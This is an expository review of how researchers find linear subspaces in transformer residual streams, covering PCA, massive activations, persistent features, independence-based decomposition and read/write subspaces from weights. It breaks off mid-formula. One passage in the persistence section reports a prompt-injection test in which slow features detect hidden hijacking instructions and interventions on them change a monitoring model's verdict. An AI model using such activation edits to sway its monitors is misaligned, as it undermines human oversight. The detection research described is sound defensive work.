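# Linear subspaces and linear readouts in the residual streams of large language models

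## The residual stream, linear readouts and what counts as a judge

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Nearly all such models are transformers, which work on long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers do. One common approach treats an activation as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions and looks for a small flat part of that space, called a linear subspace, with a recognisable role, such as carrying the answer to a question or setting the tone of a reply. Once researchers find such a subspace, they can read the activations within it while the model runs, or change them and see how the output changes.

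Many methods for finding a subspace start from labels. For example, people mark a few hundred statements as true or false, and an algorithm looks for the direction that best separates the two groups. This works, but it finds only what the labeller thought to look for, and the labeller's mistakes end up in the result. So there is much interest in finding subspaces without labels, and some confusion about which methods do.

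### From a token to a prediction

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position. The vector's length, called the model's width, is fixed. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined eighteen models with widths from 2,880 to 8,192. At the start, the vector holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. The model then passes it through a stack of blocks (32 in Llama 8B). In each block, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

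Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that one block does this:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + a_ℓ + f_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the vector going into block ℓ, a_ℓ the contribution of attention and f_ℓ that of the feed-forward network. The running total h is the residual stream. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, describes the stream as a memory that all layers share. The stream is literally a sum. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares the recorded a_ℓ + f_ℓ with the actual change in the stream and reports a median relative error of about one part in ten million, which is rounding error. Because blocks add to the stream, whatever an early block writes stays in the total until a later block writes something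 that cancels it. Every block also works in the same space, so it makes sense to ask what each part of that space does.

In most current models, attention and the feed-forward network each receive a normalised copy of the residual stream rather than the stream itself (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*). LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by one learned number and adds another. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

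After the last block the model normalises once more and multiplies the result by the unembedding W_U, a fixed matrix with one row u_i for every token in the vocabulary. That gives each token a score, its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

ℓ_i = u_i · h

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

A linear readout is any quantity that a linear map produces from an activation, and a logit is the standard example. Guda states as a proposition that, because the unembedding is linear, adding δ to the vector it receives changes the logits by exactly W_U δ, whatever the vector was before. The fixed matrix W_U therefore determines which changes matter at this last step.

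### An example in three dimensions

Suppose the stream has three dimensions and the vocabulary two tokens, *yes* and *no*, with rows u_yes = (1, 0, 1) and u_no = (0, 1, 1). Leave normalisation out for now. If the final vector is h = (2, 1, 1), the logits are

*yes*: 1·2 + 0·1 + 1·1 = 3

*no*: 0·2 + 1·1 + 1·1 = 2

and softmax gives *yes* a probability of 73%. Now take v = (1, 1, −1), whose dot product with both rows is zero. Adding four times v turns h into (6, 5, −3). All three coordinates have changed and the vector is more than three times as long, but the logits are still 3 and 2. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) calls a component of this kind invisible to the unembedding. Softmax ignores something too: adding (0, 0, 1) to h raises both logits by one and leaves the probabilities where they were.

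Once normalisation is restored, adding v changes the logits, because RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, which v has made larger. The original vector now gives logits of 2.12 and 1.41, and the altered one gives 0.62 and 0.41. *Yes* still ranks first, but its probability drops from 67% to 55%. To avoid this, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) holds the normalisation scale at its original value, which makes the rest of the path to the logits linear again.

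The unembedding of Pythia-1B, a small open model, has 50,304 rows in a space of 2,048 dimensions. With that many rows, there is usually no direction exactly orthogonal to all of them, only directions with a very weak direct effect on the logits. Some researchers call these directions the dark space. They can still influence the output, because later blocks operate on the whole vector and can turn information in these directions into something that does move the logits. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* reports that in nine networks of the GPT-2 small class, most of the computation takes place in directions roughly orthogonal to the token rows, and the feed-forward parts of the last few layers write the prediction onto those rows.

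### The linear algebra

A direction is a vector v of length one, and v · h is the amount of h that lies along it. A k-dimensional subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of k independent directions. It is usually stored as a matrix E whose k columns span the subspace, have length one and are at right angles to each other. The orthogonal projection of h onto the subspace is EEᵀh, the point in the subspace nearest to h. The remainder, (I − EEᵀ)h, lies in the orthogonal complement, which contains every vector at right angles to the subspace and has d − k dimensions in a stream of width d. In the example above, the two token rows span a plane, and its orthogonal complement is the line through the origin and (1, 1, −1).

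Single coordinates mean much less than directions. Guda notes that the stream has no preferred axes before training. Two models that start from different random weights end up with different coordinates, so using a direction from one in the other requires first working out a change of coordinates.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as A = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are perpendicular unit vectors, and Σ holds the singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … on its diagonal. A maps the i-th column of V to σ_i times the i-th column of U. If A is an unembedding matrix, a column of V with a tiny singular value is a residual-stream direction that hardly affects the logits.

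Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same decomposition, the SVD, to a table whose rows are n recorded activations with their mean subtracted. The columns of V are then the directions along which the activations vary most, with variances λ_i = σ_i²/(n − 1). Ning and colleagues point out that PCA assumes large variance means meaningful structure. This assumption can easily fail. In both models they examined, GPT-2 and LLaMA, the activation at the first position has a far larger norm than the others, and a handful of such outliers can dominate the plot.

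How many directions a set of activations really uses is a matter of how evenly the variance spreads. The participation ratio puts a number on it:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Ten equal variances give 10, and a single non-zero variance gives 1. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2 rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance.

Principal angles measure how far two subspaces overlap. If the columns of E and F are orthonormal bases for the subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of EᵀF. An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and 90° means they don't overlap along that pair of directions. Two different planes through the origin in three dimensions always share a line, so their first angle is 0° and the second is the tilt between them. In a wide residual stream, random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. With 4,096 dimensions, the cosine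 between two of them is typically about 1/64 in size, which puts the angle within a degree or so of 90°. A modest overlap between two small subspaces can therefore be far larger than chance would produce.

Researchers use directions in four ways. Probing fits the weights w of a linear readout w · h to labelled examples. Steering adds a multiple of the direction during a run, h ← h + αv. Ablation removes the direction, h ← h − (v · h)v, or a whole subspace, h ← (I − EEᵀ)h. Patching overwrites part of an activation with its value from a different run. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Finding out whether the output depends on that information requires an intervention, which can be steering, ablation or patching.

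### Why look for directions at all

The search rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. Ning and colleagues trace it to word vectors from 2013, in which *king* minus *man* plus *woman* lands near *queen*. In its general form, the hypothesis is that an activation is a sum Σ x_i e_i, where e_i is the direction of feature i and x_i is its current strength. It remains a hypothesis and has known exceptions, such as features described by Engels and others that need more than one dimension.

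A second idea, superposition, explains how a few thousand dimensions could represent many more concepts. Far more feature directions fit if they only need to be almost perpendicular, and the interference between them stays small as long as only a few are active at once. If two feature directions have a cosine of 0.1, a readout along one picks up a tenth of the other's strength. Ablating one feature therefore also removes a small part of every feature whose direction overlaps with it, so a change in the output after an ablation doesn't by itself prove that the intended feature was responsible.

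### Judges, and how far one can do without them

A judge is any source of task-specific verdicts that a procedure uses to find a subspace. Examples include people who label statements true or false, a classifier trained on their labels, and a second language model instructed to grade answers. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses the language model Gemma-3-12b-it to rate each response for coherence and for the presence of a target concept, and it uses the same protocol to build the steering vectors and to evaluate them. The researchers' checks on the grader included reviewing several hundred ratings by hand and comparing it with two other grading models. Even so, a quirk of the grader could influence how a vector is built and then raise that vector's score in the evaluation.

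We can test whether a method needs a judge by deleting every verdict from its procedure and running it again. If it finds the same subspace, it doesn't need a judge. Methods that pass this test still differ in how much they take from outside the model.

Some methods use only the model's weights. The singular directions in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* depend only on the unembedding and the final normalisation, so the choice of text can't bias the result. The weights show what a direction could do to the logits, but not how often the model uses it.

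Other methods also use unlabelled activations. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) records the residual streams of six open models at every token and every layer as they process prompts containing worked examples. It scales each vector to length one, runs PCA, and finds that 30 components account for 40–90% of the variance in streams with about 5,000 dimensions. This requires no labels, but someone still chose the prompts, and PCA on a narrow set of prompts finds the directions in which those prompts differ.

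The model's own output can also serve as the reference point. Guda takes the token with the highest logit, scales its unembedding row to a unit vector û, and splits each activation into û(ûᵀh) and the part orthogonal to it. The output partly replaces a label here, but it isn't a verdict, because the direction is the same whether the prediction is right or wrong. The Jacobian lens, a readout based on an activation's average effect on the words a model produces now or later, also uses the model's output as its reference point.

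Paired prompts use the most human knowledge. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question and proposed answer under two instructions, such as "Answer Yes or No" and "Answer A for correct or B for incorrect". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels much of what comes from the shared input and keeps what comes from the instruction. An SVD of the centred differences then yields a subspace E, typically of eight dimensions. The researchers wrote both instructions, so they know what differs within each pair, but nobody has to label the proposed answer as correct or incorrect.

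Jang and colleagues then used benchmark labels to fit a readout w for correctness and to score it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). The readout reached 0.815 when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, but only 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was *in*correct. Removing the subspace from the readout, (I − EEᵀ)w, raised the AUROC on the negated question to 0.802, even though that question was not used to find E. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not restore the AUROC. The subspace therefore passes the deletion test, but the readout fails it because fitting it requires labels, so the method as a whole is not "label-free".

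### Finding is one step, validating another

Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) provide a trickier example in *Sampling Reveals Style*. They sampled 30 answers to one prompt from a model, averaged each answer's activations at the second-to-last layer, and ran PCA on the 30 averages. They took the top two components as candidate axes of style. They then steered the model in both directions along each axis and showed the resulting texts to a grader, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which named the axis (for example, "Formality") and chose which end was positive.

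Mallavarapu and Gu describe this as discovery with "no supervision at any stage". That is true of the axes, because PCA would return the same two lines through the activation space without the grader, though they would have no names and no plus or minus end. The description doesn't fit the names, which are a language model's judgments, and most of the evidence concerns the names. On Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the automatic labels matched a style control that people had asked for unprompted, and human raters judged the labels mostly or highly accurate for the steered texts in 75.6% of ratings. The first figure falls as the similarity required to count two labels as a match rises. As a control, PCA on embeddings of the answers' text, instead of the model's activations, reached only 38.4%.

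The result for DeepSeek-7B-Chat shows the separation clearly. PCA always returns two top components, and it did so here without a judge. But only 35.3% of the labels matched anything people had asked for, because the leading components mostly tracked the structure of the answers rather than their style. Nobody would have noticed this without people or a grader to look at the output.

Using a judge for validation is therefore not a defect, provided someone checks the judge. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses Llama-3.3-70B to sort steered answers into normal, concept-related and corrupted ones, and reports 94% agreement with a human annotator on a sample. Some validation needs no verdicts, such as Guda's record of the first token at which an altered run differs from the original. Guda also reads the outputs of altered runs and sorts them into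 four categories.

Using validation scores to choose among candidate subspaces makes the result depend on the judge. Suppose a researcher extracts a candidate from each of 30 layers without labels, has a grader rate all 30 and reports the one with the highest rating. The extraction used no judge, but different ratings could have led the researcher to report a different subspace. Using a grader's scores to set the number of dimensions would create the same dependence. Jang and colleagues set theirs by checking that two halves of the data give a stable answer, and Guda by the participation ratio, within preset limits, so neither choice used a judge.

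## Subspaces found from unlabelled activations

Recorded activations without labels are the simplest data to search for subspaces, but the researcher must first choose a criterion for preferring some directions over others. One criterion is variance, which measures how widely the activations spread along a direction. Another is persistence, which measures how long a value along a direction lasts from token to token. A third is independence, which applies to the whole space and involves dividing it into parts so that knowing the activation in one part helps as little as possible in predicting it in another.

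None of these criteria involves the matrices that read the stream. An early block could write a large signal, a slowly changing signal, or noise unrelated to anything else to a direction that no later matrix reads, including the unembedding. That direction would score well on variance, persistence or independence respectively, but deleting it would change the output only slightly, through normalisation. Interventions are needed to test whether trained models contain such directions.

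### Variance

*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* reports that 30 principal components held 40–90% of the activation variance in six models. The components came from 200 prompts for each of six tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym. Each prompt had five solved examples and one unsolved query, all in the same "Q: … A: …" format.

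It's tempting to conclude that these models do their work in about 30 dimensions, but the make-up of the table can produce such a figure by itself. The table pools all layers, and every layer has its own average activation. Subtracting one overall mean leaves the differences between these averages in the table. The covariance then has two terms:

C_total = C_within + C_between

C_within is the average covariance inside a layer, and C_between is the covariance of the layer means. With L layers, C_between has rank at most L − 1. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six models, has 32 layers, so differences between layer means could span up to 31 dimensions, one more than the researchers kept. The published percentages don't separate the two terms.

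The narrow set of prompts probably inflates the figure too. When every prompt follows one template, the same markers recur, and much of the variance can come from differences between kinds of token. Query, separator and answer tokens form separate clusters in the researchers' plots. Ordinary text would add many other differences, so 30 components would probably cover less of the variance.

Failing to subtract the mean activation would further inflate the share captured by the leading directions. If the mean activation has length 10 and the total variance around it is 20, the average squared length is 120, and the direction of the mean accounts for at least 100 of that, or 83%. Centring the columns, as in the six-model experiment, avoids this.

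### Very large activations

The best-documented distortion comes from massive activations, a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they examined. In Pythia-1.4B, the share is 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the final block. Excluding the first token lowers the share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

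This may explain an apparent conflict between published dimension counts. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations, while models without such activations need hundreds. It places Llama-3-8B in the second group, with activations no higher than 30–40. Delisle and Tan's 97% for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B seems incompatible with this, unless the two counts treated the first token differently.

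A dominant first component also makes "variance explained" a poor measure of how well a method reconstructs activations. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct each activation from a few directions in a large learned list. On Qwen-2.5-7B, these explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. If that component holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the fraction of total variance missed is about (1 − w) times the fraction missed outside that component.

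Scaling each activation first largely fixes this. For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, it reduces the factor from 10.9 to 1.03. The six-model experiment also scaled its activations, so massive values probably explain less of its 40–90% than the pooled layers and uniform prompts do.

In principle any later block could subtract a massive value back to a normal size, but none does. Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026), in *Which the Eye Fears*, attribute this to a mismatch between reading and writing. They call a coordinate massive if it ever exceeds five times the median coordinate of the same activation. Three Llama models and a Qwen3 model, with 135 million to 2.56 billion parameters, have between five and ten such coordinates each. If a matrix A reads the stream, the length of its column k determines how strongly it responds to coordinate k. The researchers turn that length into a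 score:

e_k = 1 / (1 + d·G_kk / tr G), where G = AᵀA

G_kk is the squared length of column k, and tr G / d is the average squared length over all d columns. A column of average squared length scores 0.5, and a column of zeros scores 1.

Massive coordinates had median scores of 0.70–0.78 in attention's value matrix, which determines what attention copies from a position, and 0.59–0.66 in the feed-forward network's input matrices. The matrices through which both parts write to the stream scored 0.49–0.51, so both can write to these coordinates as easily as to any other. Measured updates were larger there in all four models. On this account, the values survive because later blocks keep adding to them but respond too weakly to correct them.

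The term "read-blindness" is rather strong. A score of 0.75 means that a column's squared length is a third of the average, and the median is of each coordinate's highest score across layers. A reduced weight on a huge coordinate can still produce a sizeable response.

Their retraining experiments show that no single matrix is responsible. They forced the value matrix of the 1.28-billion-parameter Llama model to be orthogonal, which makes it read every coordinate equally. The original model had ten massive coordinates. The retrained model had seven when the orthogonal matrix was frozen and ten when it could learn, and the other reading matrices still gave these coordinates little weight. Freezing the feed-forward input matrices instead cut the largest value from about 2,270 to 681, but left eleven massive coordinates.

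The order of events in training also fits this account. By step 2,300, the feed-forward network's weak reading of the future massive coordinates distinguishes them from the others, and by step 4,500 strong amplification does too. The researchers acknowledge that this order doesn't prove that weak reading causes the amplification.

Massive activations have a known role, so their direction is not an example of variance without function, even though later blocks read it weakly. Attention weights must add up to one, so a head with no relevant token still has to place its weight somewhere, usually on the first token. Delisle and Tan describe massive activations as how models do this. They remove the first component to train an autoencoder, then add it back before the activation returns to the model.

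*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also argues that massive activations serve a function. In its experiments, models of 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answer, and training recreated the outlier inside that channel. This is weaker evidence than an ablation, since training could also recreate a useless by-product. Massive values depend little on the input, so a subspace built around them can be important to the model's computation and still carry almost no information about the text being processed.

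### High variance and influence on the output

In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) kept only the leading principal components of GPT-2's activations in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
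| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Including the last 0.1% of the variance lowers perplexity from 145 to 47, so directions with very little variance matter a great deal. The eight leading directions matter too. When Salfati added equal amounts of noise along each principal direction in turn, the predictions changed by roughly the same amount on average for each direction.

In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions of highest variance at a middle block overlapped by 4% with the 128 directions that best predicted the final block's output. This is about what chance would give, though Salfati presents it as a striking mismatch. Two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream overlap by about 3% on the usual measure, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles. So in this case, high variance does not make a direction either more or less likely to predict the output.

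The six-model experiment includes a more direct test. For each of the 30 components, the researchers measured how well a weighted sum of the query's and separator's values predicted the answer token's value. They then pushed the last separator token by equal amounts along either the three best-predicted or the three worst-predicted components. In three of the four models tested, pushes along the best-predicted components changed the answer in 96–100% of trials, compared with 1–25% for the worst-predicted. In Gemma-3-27b-it, pushes along the best-predicted components changed 70% and 72% of answers on two tasks but 9% on the third.

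A component can therefore rank among the top 30 of several thousand by variance and still have little effect on the task. To pick out the useful components, the researchers had to know which token in the task was the query and which was the answer.

The variance along a direction also need not track its influence in general. If we shrink what the blocks write along a direction tenfold and enlarge every weight that reads it tenfold, the model computes the same thing, apart from normalisation, but the variance along that direction falls by a factor of 100. Directions chosen for their average effect on later words can likewise carry any share of the variance. Guda orders components by their closeness to the predicted token's direction rather than by variance.

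### Persistence over tokens

The topic and register of a passage usually persist across many tokens, so a direction whose value also persists may carry context rather than details of the current token. Activations contain a lot of information from earlier in the text. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the span of the preceding 500 activations captures up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of that overlap would exist even without information from earlier text, since 500 random vectors would span 22% of the dimensions of a 2,304-dimensional stream, and a shared mean would add more.

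To assign a timescale to a direction v, one records s_t = v · h_t at every token t of a document and subtracts the document's mean. One then computes the correlation between s_t and s_(t+k) for increasing gaps k and averages over documents. The timescale is the gap at which this correlation first falls below a fixed threshold. Finding the slowest directions, rather than measuring given ones, means maximising

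(vᵀ C_lag v) / (vᵀ C_0 v)

where C_0 is the ordinary covariance and C_lag the covariance between activations several tokens apart, averaged over a range of gaps. The denominator prevents a direction from winning merely because its variance is large.

An exploratory experiment on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents, found that few directions change slowly from token to token. The 90th percentile of the timescale was one token among random directions and principal components, and 17 tokens among directions fitted for slowness. Shuffling the tokens within each document reduced the latter to one token, so the effect depends on word order and not just on which words a document contains. About 31 directions accounted for 80% of the total excess over random ones. These directions also span a slow subspace, in which random directions had a median timescale of 25 tokens, compared with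 1.5 in the span of the top 31 principal components.

PCA misses this subspace because it doesn't use correlations between tokens. Suppose a slow signal s and a fast signal n have equal variance, and PCA returns the components (s + n)/√2 and (s − n)/√2. These are uncorrelated at any one token. Each is only half as correlated with its own later values as s is with its own, but their sum is proportional to s. A slow signal spread over dozens of components leaves only a faint trace in each.

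The slow directions mostly tracked the text's register, subject area, page formatting and boilerplate from scraped websites. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include changing the slow subspace to measure the effect on the output. A direction that encoded only the style of a page header would have a long timescale whether or not the model used it.

Better evidence of an effect comes from Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They first checked ordinary sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature became active, later activations stayed shifted along its direction. The shift faded faster in control texts made of sentences from different documents, so part of it depends on the document as a whole. They then built an autoencoder that learns a persistence λ_j between 0 and 1 for each feature j:

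state_j(t) = λ_j · state_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

Here a_j(t) is the feature's activation at the current token. The state decays by half in about seven tokens when λ = 0.9 and in about 69 when λ = 0.99. Training adjusts λ only to improve reconstruction, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should be slow. Most features turned out to be fast, and a few were slow.

A linear probe on the slowest features predicted the subject of the text nearly as well as a probe on features chosen with subject labels. In a test on prompt injection, where a text contains hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, the injection remained detectable from the slow features over long contexts, and intervening on them changed a monitoring model's verdict. So some slow directions influence the output, though selecting directions by λ doesn't guarantee that they will. Slow features have the best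 chance of influencing the output in tasks like this one, which require remembering something over a long context.

### Independence between parts

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduced neighbour distance minimisation, which divides up the entire space, whereas methods based on variance or persistence pick out only a few directions. The method starts from the idea that many features exclude each other. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "cat". A model can pack such features into a small shared subspace because they never interfere, but it should keep features that often occur together in perpendicular subspaces.

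The method works as follows:

1. Record activations h from a large set of texts.
2. Multiply each one by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space without changing any distances.
3. Cut the coordinates of Rh into equal parts. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, the parts start at 32 dimensions each.
4. Within each part, find every activation's nearest neighbour among the others. The neighbour may differ from part to part.
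5. Adjust R by gradient descent to make these distances smaller on average, and repeat.
6. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between each pair of parts, meaning how much one reveals about the other. Merge pairs above a threshold, and stop when none remain.

A small example shows why short distances between neighbours indicate a good cut. Suppose the first two of three dimensions always hold one of three mutually exclusive features, and the third holds one of two other features, all at varying strengths. When the activations are projected onto the first two dimensions, they lie on three lines, so each has a close neighbour. A cut that groups the first dimension with the third mixes unrelated features, so the points spread over a plane and neighbours are further apart.

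The link to independence runs through entropy, which measures how spread out a variable is and which one can estimate from the logarithm of nearest-neighbour distances. The total correlation of the parts X_1, …, X_S is

C = Σ_s H(X_s) − H(X_1, …, X_S)

and it is zero exactly when the parts are independent. Rotation doesn't change the joint entropy on the right, so lowering the entropy of the separate parts must lower C. Huang and Hahn call this a heuristic interpretation, and it is one, because their method minimises the distances themselves, not their logarithms. Parts with large distances therefore count for more than the entropy argument would give them.

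They tested the method on a toy network that represents 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features form two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time, and the trained network represents the two groups in perpendicular subspaces. Starting from two-dimensional parts, the method recovered two six-dimensional parts, each depending almost exclusively on one group. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, the result was close to the true division but imperfect, because R sometimes converged to a poor solution.

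The method assumes that trained transformers have orthogonal subspaces to find. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on tokens that combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes. Tracking every combination would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance fell to about 10, and each process had its own orthogonal subspace. Even when the processes were not fully independent, the models first learned a separated version and only later added dimensions for the dependencies. These results support the assumption, although natural text has no known list of independent processes to check against.

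Huang and Hahn tested their method on GPT-2 Small, using two tasks whose internal mechanism earlier work had mapped. They replaced one part of an activation at a time with its value from an altered prompt and checked whether the effect was concentrated in one part. They measured this with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and near 1 when one part has nearly all of it. They regard anything above 0.6 as satisfactory. Their method averaged 0.71 over five tests, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features, 0.38 and 0.32 for two PCA-based divisions, and 0.21 for random rotations.

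The 0.71 is the best score from 24 settings, and Huang and Hahn chose the setting using these same tests. Known mechanisms therefore influenced which division they reported, even though training used no labels. The lead over PCA doesn't depend on that choice, because even the worst setting scored 0.52, but the lead over the feature clusters is less certain.

One of the five tests also shows that a part can have high variance, or be independent of the others, and still have little effect on a given task. The prompt had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and Huang and Hahn swapped in activations from a prompt with 1701. Of the 13 parts at that layer, one with 64 dimensions and less than 4% of the variance lowered the probability of a valid later year by 29.7 percentage points. The two parts with the most variance, which together held about 40% of the total, lowered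 it by 1.2 and 0.7 points. Most of the parts had almost no effect. They may well matter for other tasks, but the method would also separate out a part that held pure noise, since noise is independent of everything.

The parts often have a consistent meaning. At one layer of GPT-2, separate parts held the current token, the previous token, the position and the topic. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that falsely state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for his field. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. This rose to 100% when they patched in just one 256-dimensional part from a prompt with an invented name, about which the model knows nothing. Patching the same part from a prompt that disrupted copying from the context did not change how often the model answered from memory. A different part, with 64 dimensions, affected only copying.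 PCA and the other baselines typically gave parts that affected both copying and recall. Nobody has mapped the full mechanism in this model.

The division is still coarse. Merging can only enlarge the initial parts, so no part in GPT-2 can have fewer than 32 dimensions. Huang and Hahn expect variables with few possible values, such as sentiment, to occupy much smaller subspaces, which this version of the method would not separate from other material. They also found no clear interpretation for some of the smaller parts.

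## Subspaces read from the model's weights

Researchers can also identify subspaces from the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, which methods based on variance, persistence and independence do not use. The weights of each reading matrix show which directions it responds to more strongly than others, but finding out what the model does with those directions still requires an intervention.

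### Read and write subspaces

Inside each block, the query, key and value matrices of attention and the input matrix of the feed-forward network read from the residual stream. The output matrices of attention and the feed-forward network write to it. The unembedding also reads from the stream.

The SVD, A = UΣVᵀ, gives each of these matrices a subspace, whose dimension k the researcher has to choose. If A reads from the stream, the first k columns of V span its read subspace, because A amplifies those directions the most. If A writes to the stream, the first k columns of U span its write subspace, because its largest outputs lie along those directions.

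To check whether one part can pass information to another, one compares the first part's write subspace with the second part's read subspace. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning*, measure the overlap by the mean squared cosine of the principal angles:

overlap = ‖EᵀF‖² / k

E and F are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Identical subspaces score 1, perpendicular ones score 0, and random ones average k/d. Other researchers average the cosines without squaring them, which gives larger numbers. For two random 11-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional stream, the squared measure averages 0.09 and the unsquared one about 0.25. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without the random baseline for the same measure.

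### A small model that adds

In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained one-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream to add two numbers modulo 97, so that 60 + 50 gives 13. This case is small enough to follow completely. The input has three tokens, a, b and "=", and the model gives its answer at the "=". The models use no normalisation, so the next matrix acts directly on the stream's contents.

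These models show grokking, meaning they generalise long after memorising their training examples. Every model that generalised had fitted its training data within 250 steps but took 6,500 to 21,000 steps to reach 95% accuracy on new sums. Seven others memorised the data but never reached that accuracy.

Such models represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, and each frequency needs two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine. Mehendale and Chopra therefore compared subspaces of 11 dimensions, two for each of five main frequencies and one for a constant. The table gives mean cosines of the principal angles. The range in the last column covers three groups of models with different training settings.

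| Subspaces compared | Generalised | Only memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Attention writes, feed-forward network reads | 0.923 | 0.839–0.947 |
| Feed-forward network writes, unembedding reads | 0.885 | not reported |
| Feed-forward network reads, feed-forward network writes | 0.330 | 0.218–0.271 |
| Random subspaces | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The feed-forward network reads almost exactly the directions that attention writes to, and the unembedding reads most of the directions that the feed-forward network writes to. Within the feed-forward network, though, the input and output directions are largely unrelated. This may help keep the output from overwriting the input, since both are summed in the residual stream.

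Models that only memorised the answers score about as high, so 0.923 doesn't show that the model has learned to add. The design of the task probably explains the high scores. The token at the answer position is always "=", so all information there about a and b has arrived through attention. The feed-forward network has to read what attention writes, whether it adds the numbers or looks up a memorised answer.

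Training then strengthens the match. As Ruscio and Thompson point out, the gradient of a matrix is a sum of products δaᵀ, where a is an input to the matrix and δ is the error signal at its output. The gradient therefore does not change a reading matrix along directions its inputs never contain, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, gradually removes the matrix's random initial values there. In the models that only memorised, the overlap rose with weight decay, which fits this account. It was 0.839 with weak weight decay, 0.918 with medium and 0.947 with the strongest, though the last figure comes from a single model.

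The embedding, the table of starting vectors for the tokens, stores the five main frequencies in directions that overlap with the feed-forward network's read subspace only at chance level (0.252). Attention evidently moves the numbers into new directions before the feed-forward network reads them. Even in a one-layer model, then, the direction that carries a number can change from one point to the next.

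Models that generalise need fewer directions than models that don't. Mehendale and Chopra cut each matrix down to its leading singular directions and counted how many it took to keep the outputs within 10% of the original. The count fell from 27–53 per matrix three thousand steps before a model generalised to 9–14 three thousand steps after. Models that never generalised still needed two to nine times as many at the end of training. The low count is a sign of learning rather than its cause, because forcing a low rank from the start never made the transformers generalise reliably sooner.

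Ruscio and Thompson found something similar in full-sized models. They compared 14 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The 50 directions along which activations vary most contained 2.08 times the share of the change to the query and key matrices expected by chance. For the writing matrices, the 50 directions that the unembedding amplifies most contained only 1.10 times the share expected by chance. In Pythia-410M, the query and key pattern also appeared after further training on plain text, and was stronger than after two kinds of post-training. So it seems to reflect the inputs that a matrix receives more than the goal of the training. The effect is also modest, since at a width of 4,096, twice the share expected by chance is only 2.4% of the change.

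### From pairs of parts to a whole model

A cut-off at k treats the strongest direction and the k-th as equals and ignores the rest. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, avoids the cut-off by weighting each direction by its strength. If W writes and R reads, the coupling coefficient is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

and its square works out as

C² = Σ p_i q_j cos²θ_ij

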